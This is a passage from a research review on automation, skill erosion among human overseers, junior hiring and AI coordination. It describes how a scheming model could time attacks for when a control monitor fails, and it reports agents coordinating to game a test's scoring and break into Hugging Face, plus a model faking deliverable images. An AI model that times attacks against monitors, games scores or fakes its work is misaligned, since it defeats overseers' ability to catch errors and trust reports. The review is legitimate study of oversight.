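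### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants had an AI assistant beside the problems, preloaded with each problem and its solution. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems, which everyone did unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The table shows results for those three problems.

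| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could solve those problems without knowing any mathematics. The rules removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the other, which left more people who were weak at mathematics in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in how often people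 skipped problems could have been due to chance.

Most of the skill loss in the second experiment occurred among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints. The groups had scored about the same on the pretest, but participants had again chosen how to use the AI.

The AI users probably did worse because they had practised less and were less willing to make an effort, since people are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately after the AI use and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Research on calculators also gives some reason to doubt that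 AI assistance erodes skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, though a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate.

Persistence matters to an overseer even if she has kept her knowledge, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent longer on the tasks where they caught a hidden defect. But Liu and colleagues measured persistence on short problems, and someone who gives up on a fraction problem when paid a fixed fee may still persist in checking a payment she is responsible for.

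### What pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than programmers or endoscopists have worked with AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 16 airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots had and graded their performance. According to Inside Science, they turned off the autopilot, then the display that tells pilots how to steer, and finally everything, so that the crew had to keep track of the whole flight in their heads.

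The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner said of the mental picture of a flight, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it".

This is much closer to integration work than finding a polyp is, because a pilot has to combine speed, heading, time and the flight plan, and notice when they no longer agree. If the same holds elsewhere, a person could keep every separable skill she is tested on and still lose the ability to combine the results.

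The study's design is too weak to establish that conclusion. The sample was small, and the researchers had no scores from before the pilots started using automation, so they inferred skill loss from the pilots' current weaknesses. Some of the weaker skills may always have been harder. Casner and colleagues also concluded that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. If so, supervising doesn't have to erode skill, and whether it does depends largely on what the supervisor does while the machine works.

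### The accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, its accountants had used software that automated fixed asset accounting, which records how long-lived property loses value. The firm then switched to a program that automated less, in order to simplify its computer systems. Experienced accountants found they had forgotten how to do the work themselves and had to relearn it on the job. One told the researchers that people with automation don't start to "contemplate the deep origin of things".

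Fixed asset accounting requires a good deal of integration work. A company's accounts and its tax return follow different rules, so the same property can lose value at different rates in each. Both sets of figures can be correct by their own rules while the difference between them grows for years, and by the time someone tries to correct the mismatch, its source is hard to trace. As with the two accident reports, checking either document alone won't reveal the problem.

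The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at the software's supplier and an expert from a national accounting association. They concluded that the accountants, as they relied more on the software, paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence, and assessed its output less carefully. These changes reinforced one another, because people who understand less have more reason to rely on the software. Workers and managers may not notice the loss of skill while the software is running, and this firm found out only because it took the software away.

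The case is good evidence that such a loss can happen, but poor evidence of how common or severe it is. The researchers relied on what people remembered and never tested their skills. They came across the problem by chance while asking about automation in general. The new program also created more manual work, so some of the accountants' difficulty probably came from the heavier workload. The old program was specialised accounting software that predates chat models, and chat models may affect skills differently.

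Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He may be right about the benefit, since seven years of saved labour could easily be worth more than a period of relearning. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that losing an obsolete skill does no harm. The trouble arises when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, which describes an overseer better than someone who has handed the work over entirely.

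### Skills tested and skills needed

The studies of pilots and accountants are the closest to integration work, but they give the weakest evidence that automation caused the skill loss. Shen and Tamkin's study is the next most relevant because it assigned people to groups at random and tested debugging, a form of error-catching, but its participants examined short pieces of code. Liu and colleagues also randomised, but they tested arithmetic and reading. A researcher can score fractions consistently for hundreds of people, whereas an expert has to assess each answer to judge whether someone understood a whole case.

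AI companies' usage data don't solve this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data cover very large numbers of people but show only how they use the abilities they have, and that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. It adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Usage data are an even poorer guide to integration work, since conversation logs rarely show what the user failed to connect.

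The better-controlled studies may therefore overstate or understate the risk to oversight. People may keep integration skill longer than the skills these studies measured, because they still use it in the work AI leaves them. Or they may lose it sooner, because it depends on following a whole case and nobody tests them on it. Casner's study is some evidence that they lose it sooner, but it included only 16 pilots.

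The alternating design used in Poland could help answer the question. Researchers could give each doctor a few complete patient files before the software arrived and again some months later. Some files would contain a planted conflict, such as a report that rules out the cause of bleeding without mentioning that part of the bowel was never examined. If doctors found as many growths as before but fewer conflicts, the loss would not be visible in the detection rate alone. A control group at centres without AI would show how much of any change was due to time or a heavier workload.

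## How practice produces people who can check

The Polish doctors and the accountants had skills to lose because they had once done the work without software. People who start after the software arrives have to acquire those skills some other way. That is a problem for oversight if, as Gan suggests, people learn to judge work largely by producing it.

### The supply of evaluators

Gan expresses this idea in two equations. One describes how a worker's skill at evaluation changes from year to year:

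v(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × v(t) + Φ(λ × e(t) × h(t))

Next year's skill, v(t + 1), is this year's skill minus the fraction δ that fades, plus what she learns from practice. Practice is the execution work she does herself, which equals the share of her job that is execution, e, times the human labour AI leaves in it, h. The constant λ and the function Φ turn practice into skill.

Suppose a claims handler has a skill level of 100. She loses 10 percent of her skill each year but gains 10 points from handling a full load of claims, so she stays at 100. If AI takes over three-quarters of the execution and her learning falls in proportion, she gains only 2.5 points a year. Her skill falls to about 69 after five years and continues to decline towards 25.

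The other equation describes the number of senior evaluators, S:

S(t + 1) = (1 − r) × S(t) + μ × N(t − L)

Each year a fraction r of the seniors leave, and new ones come at a rate μ from the N people who entered the occupation L years earlier. A cut in hiring therefore does not affect the number of seniors for L years. For example, an insurer might have 100 senior handlers, lose 3.3 percent of them a year (the rate in Gan's illustration), and need ten years to turn a recruit into a senior. If it halves its hiring, it will still have 100 seniors after ten years and about 92 after fifteen. The number eventually falls to 50, but it takes about 31 years to reach 75.

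An organisation's capacity to evaluate work is the number of seniors times their average skill at evaluating it. Any firm that hires fewer juniors will have fewer seniors later, however people learn, so only a fall in how well each senior checks would show that practice in doing the work matters.

Nobody has tested the delayed effect. Gan's data end in 2025, before people hired since the release of ChatGPT could have become seniors. He did test for a near-term effect by comparing people aged 22 to 30 with people aged 35 to 64 in a US government survey. Young workers' employment did not fall more in execution-heavy occupations after 2022. But the test covered only people in the labour force and measured whether they had a job, so a graduate who wanted to handle claims and ended up working in a café would count as employed.

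AI can also strain evaluators immediately by giving them more to check. In Gan's example, software can check a fifth of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60 percent gets checked. If AI doubles the output and the number of evaluators stays the same, only 40 percent gets checked.

Economists disagree about which kinds of practice produce evaluators. Gan argues that all execution work does. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that only work where the AI tool's output cannot be trusted does, because practising anything else builds a fluency that the tool already supplies. On that view, juniors get less useful practice as the tool improves, even if they do all their work unaided. The paper's remedy is "frontier apprenticeship", in which a firm has juniors do some of the difficult work without AI and accepts lower quality for a while.

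The claims handler's case suggests otherwise. She recognised the street from an ordinary claim she had read the week before, which software could have read instead. If people often catch mismatches this way, giving juniors only the difficult cases would not teach them what they need. But the example is invented, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of practice.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

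Gan and Gan examine what happens to staff who already have the skill when their employer also automates the checking. In their model, an organisation uses an automated checker that is out of action a fifth of the time, in long spells. Each period, the organisation decides how much routine work to leave to its staff for practice and how much to spend on training them. Staff who get neither practice nor training lose 15 percent of their skill per period. Gan and Gan calculated the cheapest policy for three checkers of different quality, assuming in each case that staff wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work.

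| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Stronger | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, the organisation with the stronger checker drops practice even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every error. It does so because skill adds very little while the checker works. Cutting staff skill from the level in the top row to the level in the bottom row would let through about 335 more errors per 1,000 with the weaker checker, but only about 6 more with the stronger one. Practice also means giving up the speed of full automation, and the first few hours of training are a smaller sacrifice. So the organisation keeps a little training but no practice.

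These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from workplace data. The result also depends on human skill and the checker largely providing the same kind of help. A better tool that gave experts more to interpret could instead make their skill more valuable. The colonoscopy and aviation studies are consistent with the model, but none shows that employers cut practice for this reason.

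Even in the model, the stronger checker is better on average. Over a long run of working and failed periods, an organisation with the stronger checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for one with the weaker checker. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. An insurer might reasonably accept that, unless errors are more common when the checker fails. That could easily happen, because a new kind of claim might both confuse the software and lead staff into mistakes.

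The timing matters more if an AI system could be causing errors on purpose. In the safety approach called AI control, developers assume that a model may be working against them, and they use a weaker model that they trust to pick out suspicious outputs for people to audit. Gan and Gan point out that such protocols assume an audit will reveal any attack, even though the auditors' skill may have faded. An attacker that could choose when to act would wait for the monitor to fail after a long period of working well. At that point, the organisation with the stronger checker misses 78.5 percent of errors.

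An organisation can limit the damage without more skilled staff by stopping more work for a second look. If the staff in the bottom row accept false alarms on 20 percent of sound work, they catch 50.6 percent of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5 percent. The organisation can also suspend the work until the checker is back. Otherwise it needs a minimum standard for unaided detection. Requiring staff to be able to catch half of errors at any time adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the strongest. An organisation that bears only part of the harm from errors has less reason to pay for skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors at the first failure instead of 50 percent.

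Retraining people after the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill per period, and has to wait four periods for new training to have any effect. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the three periods after the failure begins. To stay at 1 or above throughout, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, which is 37 percent more skill than the work requires. It could start with less if trained people were already due to arrive or if doing the checks by hand restored skill sooner.

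### Fewer juniors

The number of future evaluators who get any practice depends partly on how many juniors employers hire. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorts occupations into five groups by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues (2023). Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

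Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people have Claude do the work outright, and did not appear where people mainly use it for help. We would expect this pattern if the evaluator-pipeline argument is right, but headcounts don't measure what anyone learned.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied employment within firms, using résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US companies. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, by about 9 percent after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Again the main cause was slower hiring.

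In their analysis of the advertisements, tasks that AI can do became less likely to appear in advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, but tasks typical of senior jobs did not measurably move into them. If the advertisements reflect the work, juniors are losing some execution work without gaining the judgment work that would have come later in their careers.

Interviews with software engineers in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) suggest that seniors with AI tools now do the work they would once have passed to beginners. One senior who had let many juniors go asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" Only one senior thought that what juniors learn had hardly changed.

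### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They call their findings descriptive, and part of the gap began before generative AI. The gap fell to 9 points when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also controlled for interest rates and remote work. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be how AI has its effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

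Remote work is another possible explanation. Gan reports that when Lambert and Schindler included both AI exposure and exposure to working from home in their analysis of hiring, the AI effect shrank sharply and often disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to their payroll data and still found a gap of about 15 points.

Young workers have also lost ground in these occupations without AI. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites Meng and Chen's finding of similar relative declines around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), young workers' relative decline in a US household survey shrank from 12.7 to 2.0 percent under a different statistical specification, though it persisted in administrative records. Fairlie and Wu (2026),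 in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

The decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger found is hard to explain by automation alone, because it began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If the firms were too optimistic about AI, hiring could recover. They also found no evidence that junior employment at the firms adopting AI was more sensitive to changes in interest rates.

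The number of future evaluators depends more on whether the decline in junior hiring lasts than on its cause. An insurer that stops recruiting because of interest rates will be as short of senior staff in ten years as one that stops because of AI. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because lower interest rates might restore hiring but would not give recruits any practice if AI does their work.

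### Rules that require practice

Some industries already require people to keep practising. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator in the United States must do the job for at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

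Such rules have some empirical support. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience. But the study did not randomly assign practice, and pilots who sought out manual flying may have been better at it anyway.

It is also easy to require practice without finding out whether anyone does it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

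The regulations require a minimum number of shifts or landings, but overseers need enough skill to catch errors. For example, three landings in 90 days may do little for a pilot's mental picture of the flight, which was the weak point in Casner's simulator study. Gan and Gan would instead set a target for detecting errors, base the amount of unaided checking on it, and test whether people meet the target.

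### Training instead of routine work

An organization can keep people who are able to check without keeping every task that taught them. If an insurer can teach its claims handlers with exercises, it can let AI settle the claims. Gan and Gan accept this possibility and cite a 2011 review of medical education, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than ordinary clinical training. A simulator can also expose operators in an afternoon to emergencies they might not meet in a career. But the review's finding covers only specific skills, and Gan and Gan note that exercises may not reproduce the range of cases that people meet in routine work.

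Planted errors can show whether the training works. An employer should test reviewers with and without the automated checker, and score the checker alone on the same cases. If the reviewers and the checker contribute independent evidence, the squared sensitivity (d′²) of the unaided reviewers plus that of the checker should equal that of the reviewers using the checker. If the aided reviewers score lower than this, it suggests that the evidence overlaps or that reviewers are deferring to the checker. Retesting the checker on new work would also show whether it had begun to fail unnoticed.

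Such tests measure slow decline poorly. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the uncertainty in one reviewer's squared d′ is about twice the loss the model predicts from one period without practice. An employer would need to combine many reviewers' results or wait several periods. The tests also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

Employers could also make checking AI the entry-level job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a possible career in outsourced customer service in which workers start by taking calls, then handle difficult cases, judge quality, and finally design the AI's conversations. Juniors would practise on AI output along the way. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer people instead. Correcting someone else's work may also teach less than doing it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results suggest that how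 much people learn may depend largely on how closely they question the AI.

AI developers face the same choice about their own researchers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the understanding of systems they need to spot errors. They also expect automation to free up time for oversight, and they expect AI systems' work to be easier to audit than a person's because it is logged in detail. To find out which effect is larger, they propose that companies track how researchers spend their time and review how well oversight has worked.

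Most of this evidence concerns detection, and Gan and Gan explicitly leave coordination out of their model. Their figures from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, show that the number of people doing each kind of work can grow at different rates. Reviewers there assess individual papers, while area chairs reconcile the reviews and help reach decisions. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60 percent. The conference began to require authors to review, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The requirement did not cover area chairs, whose number rose by 32 percent, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. These are only headcounts, but a training programme that measured detection alone could produce the same imbalance in skills.

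Training can teach some kinds of coordination, as the I-PASS routine for handing over patients suggests. But the people who designed the routine knew what tends to get lost in a handoff. Exercises are harder to design for mismatches that nobody has anticipated.

An insurer could get round this by using its old files. Its staff will have found, by chance, conflicts between claims that no procedure was designed to find. The insurer could give trainees several weeks of old files containing some of these conflicts, without telling them there is anything to find, and later test them on files containing other kinds of conflict. If they caught those as often as handlers who had spent the same time settling whole claims, exercises could replace much of the routine work. If they caught only the kinds they had practised, the insurer would have to keep giving juniors whole claims to settle, even though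 its software could settle them faster.

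## Whether AI can do the coordinating and checking itself

An insurer has reason to keep its claims handlers in practice only if it still needs people to notice conflicts between claims. If AI can coordinate work and catch errors better than people can, it matters much less that task lists leave out coordinating and checking, or that people lose those skills. This objection is serious because AI agents now carry out long projects on their own.

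### Technical and organisational difficulty

After a merger, a human resources employee has to determine the date from which the employer counts a group of workers' years of service. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and because the deadline is close, it matters whom she asks first.

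*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is when the worker already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find or obtain those things from other people and other work, or to reconcile them. A task can have either without the other. The two drivers' claims were technically easy, and the only difficulty was that the evidence against each was in the other file.

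Barres and his co-authors list six conditions that create organisational difficulty. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the papers describing 522 prominent benchmarks (standard tests for scoring AI models) and record which of the conditions each benchmark is said to include.

| Condition | What makes the work harder | Benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | The task affects other work, or depends on it | 19 |
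| Information structure | Other people or systems hold the facts, or sources conflict | 66 |
| Authority structure | Someone else has the right to decide or approve | 27 |
| Temporal structure | Order, deadlines and waiting matter | 34 |
| Incentive structure | The people involved want different things | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | Conditions change while the work is under way | 45 |

Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23 percent, claim any of the six, and about half of those claim just one. Even these mostly simplify office life. Of the 66 information benchmarks, 4 include knowledge that a colleague holds, and authority is often a written policy that the AI must follow.

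The count may be somewhat low, because a benchmark can include a condition that its paper doesn't describe. Coverage is also growing, from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 in 2026. Still, a high score on most well-known benchmarks is weak evidence that an AI system could have settled the service date. The missing tests don't show that it would fail, and Barres and colleagues think this kind of ability is probably not unique to people.

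### Whole projects instead of tasks

Tests of whole projects are closer to integration work than tests of single tasks are. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for freelance clients, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. The agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, when models were close to human level on some shorter professional tasks.

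Integration doesn't explain all of that gap. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 35.7 percent. Inconsistencies between files, such as a house that changed appearance from one view to the next, affected 14.8 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also traced many failures to agents that couldn't check and fix their own work.

The projects therefore contain a fair amount of integration, but only the kind one person can do alone. The researchers excluded work that required talking to the client or being part of a team, and the freelancers supplied all the information an agent needed. For this reason, Barres and colleagues count the index among the benchmarks that claim none of their six conditions.

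The index's grading method is relevant to the criticism of task lists. The researchers first tried scoring each project against a detailed list of requirements, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards. So they switched to having people judge each deliverable as a whole.

Agents have improved quickly on this test. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on an update by the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Within about a year, the 2025 result was no longer good evidence that whole projects were safe from automation.

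AI checking contributed to the July result. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety thought this loop helped turn extra spending into better work. But when the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with AI, the AI evaluators overrated one new model by a factor of nearly three and another by about two and a half. In one project, a model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D object, and only someone who opened the 3D file and examined its geometry could tell.

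These two results are compatible because a reviewer that finds some of the faults improves the work even if it misses many others, while a grader that misses many faults makes the work look much better than it is. An overseer who receives work that an AI reviewer has already passed is in the grader's position, since the remaining faults are the ones the reviewer missed.

The human evaluators needed only about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which an overseer at work normally doesn't have. They agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, though agreement is easier when nearly all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

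High scores on the index also don't guarantee that an agent can do an employee's work. When the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its staff, according to Hong (2026).

### Teams of agents

Developers can also split a large job among several agents, but each agent then sees only its part, a problem managers also have with people.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine: a manager agent and eight coders, each responsible for one module. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Neither the single agent nor the team could both catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, the two targets they were given.

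The team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. When the job was to build a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone.

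To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. In an analysis that pooled the models, controlling for these three behaviours shrank the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The researchers call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, the social psychologists' term for people in a group each leaving a problem to the others. This explanation fit the recommender results much less well.

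Group chat and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file, and to write a safety specification for everyone. The two measures seem to have worked differently. Naming a safety lead got the agents to test and repair the program, which gave the team more evidence. The specification raised the safety score without any more testing, apparently by making each agent more cautious, which in signal detection terms mostly moved the team's threshold.

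All the agents in that study shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve and made the users compete for something limited. They compared these teams with a single agent that served everybody. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other.

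| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a request, such as eating early because of a medicine. Single agents honoured the request about twice as often as teams. It nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time. At the clinic, in 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. This resembles a hospital shift handoff in which someone passed on the information but nobody acted on it.

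Many of these failures were easy to fix. Software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages recovered 73 percent of Opus 5's failed orders, while rerunning the same cases without it recovered 46 percent. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic team to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent.

AI agents clearly have trouble coordinating, but the trouble doesn't look permanent, and AI agents filled the helpful roles in both studies. No remedy worked everywhere. A lead agent helped with the computing budget but not with group orders. Paliskara and colleagues found what worked by examining failures across the whole group, with a good deal of help from language models, and then changing how the agents were arranged. Somebody in a working company would have to do the same.

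### Agents that join human teams

Google tried giving some integration work to an agent. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied this agent, which joined the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at the company. It scheduled meetings and filed bugs without being asked, and it was meant to point out when a project drifted away from the team's earlier decisions, which is very similar to noticing that two files conflict.

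In interviews with 17 users, the researchers found that the agent struggled with the unwritten practices that teams relied on. Users also felt that it should gradually earn the freedom to act on its own. The study didn't measure how often the agent was right, and all 17 users worked at one company.

Better records may not solve the problem of unwritten practices. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, argue that a plan can sit unchanged in a shared folder while its meaning for the work changes. An agent that follows the plan faithfully may do the wrong thing. They say articulation work continues when agents join a team, and people and agents have to keep re-establishing what matters now. They base this on earlier research and three cases, and have not tested their framework.

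### How far coordination costs can fall

Suppose nonetheless that AI takes over most routine coordination. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models what would happen to managers. Each worker takes up some of a manager's time, and AI reduces it:

time per worker = f + (c − f) ÷ (1 + γK)

Here c is the time per worker without AI, K is the amount of AI, and γ measures how well AI cuts routine coordination. The floor, f, is the time for consequential decisions that people can't easily try out first, such as whether a newspaper runs a contested story.

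Suppose a claims manager spends 10 percent of her time on each handler, so she can manage 10. If AI cuts routine coordination to a tenth and there is no floor, each handler takes 1 percent of her time and she can manage 100. If there is a floor of 2 percent, AI reduces only the other 8 percent, so each handler takes 2.8 percent and she can manage about 36. She can never manage more than 50, however much AI the company adds.

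Whether people keep a role depends on the floor, which Farach assumes rather than measures. He cites a test in which models chose the right path 62.3 percent of the time when the deciding evidence had already appeared, and 21.0 percent when it would emerge only after much more work. This suggests that the second kind of decision is hard for AI, but it is little evidence about whether people make such decisions better. He also notes that computation can replace judgment when parallel trials are quick and easy to run. For example, an agent that can build and test both versions of a program doesn't need anyone to predict which will work.

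### Will some checking always stay with people?

Many arguments about the future of work assume that people will keep coordinating and checking, because somebody must answer for the result and somebody must have the right to decide. Barres and colleagues use a distinction from economics to show that these requirements may guarantee people little control. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control, which depends partly on having the relevant knowledge. A law can reserve formal authority for a person, but if the AI system has the relevant knowledge and that person doesn't, the system has most of the real authority.

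There is a case against a permanent human role in coordinating and checking. An insurer that pays the wrong driver loses the money whether a handler or a program approved the payment, so liability alone doesn't require a person to read the claim. People can also give AI more authority over time. Google's users wanted the agent to earn its freedom, which implies giving it more as its record improves. Pooled experiments on people working with AI suggest that when the AI becomes better than the reviewer at spotting errors, the reviewer's corrections can make the results worse.

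The better argument for human oversight holds even if AI is good at coordination. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game a test's scoring, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barres and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that agents can organise themselves at scale. They distinguish the ability to work within an organisation from respect for its rules, and an agent can have the first without the second. Agents pursuing the wrong aim can do more damage if they coordinate well, and an AI reviewer built on the same model may share the fault.

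The skill a human overseer needs depends on how reliable the AI is. Chan and colleagues compare AI assistance to programming languages that spare developers from writing machine instructions. Compilers translate the code into those instructions, which hardly any developer now reads, and software is no worse as a result. Compilers follow fixed rules and rarely fail. If AI became as reliable, a claims handler could stop comparing claims without harming anyone, but an agent that gets 41 percent of projects right is far from that reliable.

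Chan and colleagues also distinguish how much oversight a process needs from how much people can provide. More capable AI might make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for oversight. But it also produces more work in less time, and individual decisions may carry higher stakes, both of which increase the need. Even if people check far fewer outputs, they may have to judge larger pieces of work.

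The two targets in the sepsis experiment contradict each other, as the two drivers' accounts did. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost is at least $1,445 per patient, which is over the cost target. An AI system could easily do this sum and report the conflict. But choosing which target to give up means deciding how much it is worth spending to avoid missing a case. The hospital has to make that decision, and if nobody there understands how the targets interact, the agents will make it by default.

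An insurer that hands its claims to agents could face the same kind of conflict. One agent might settle claims quickly to meet a speed target, while another recovers overpayments to meet a savings target. A customer could then receive a payment in March and a demand to return it in April, even though both agents met their targets and their weekly totals looked excellent. To see the problem, the overseer would have to follow one customer through both processes, as the clerks at Cabot Bank did when they began working by account. Although she would no longer need to remember a street name from the week before, she would need to know which pieces of work to compare.
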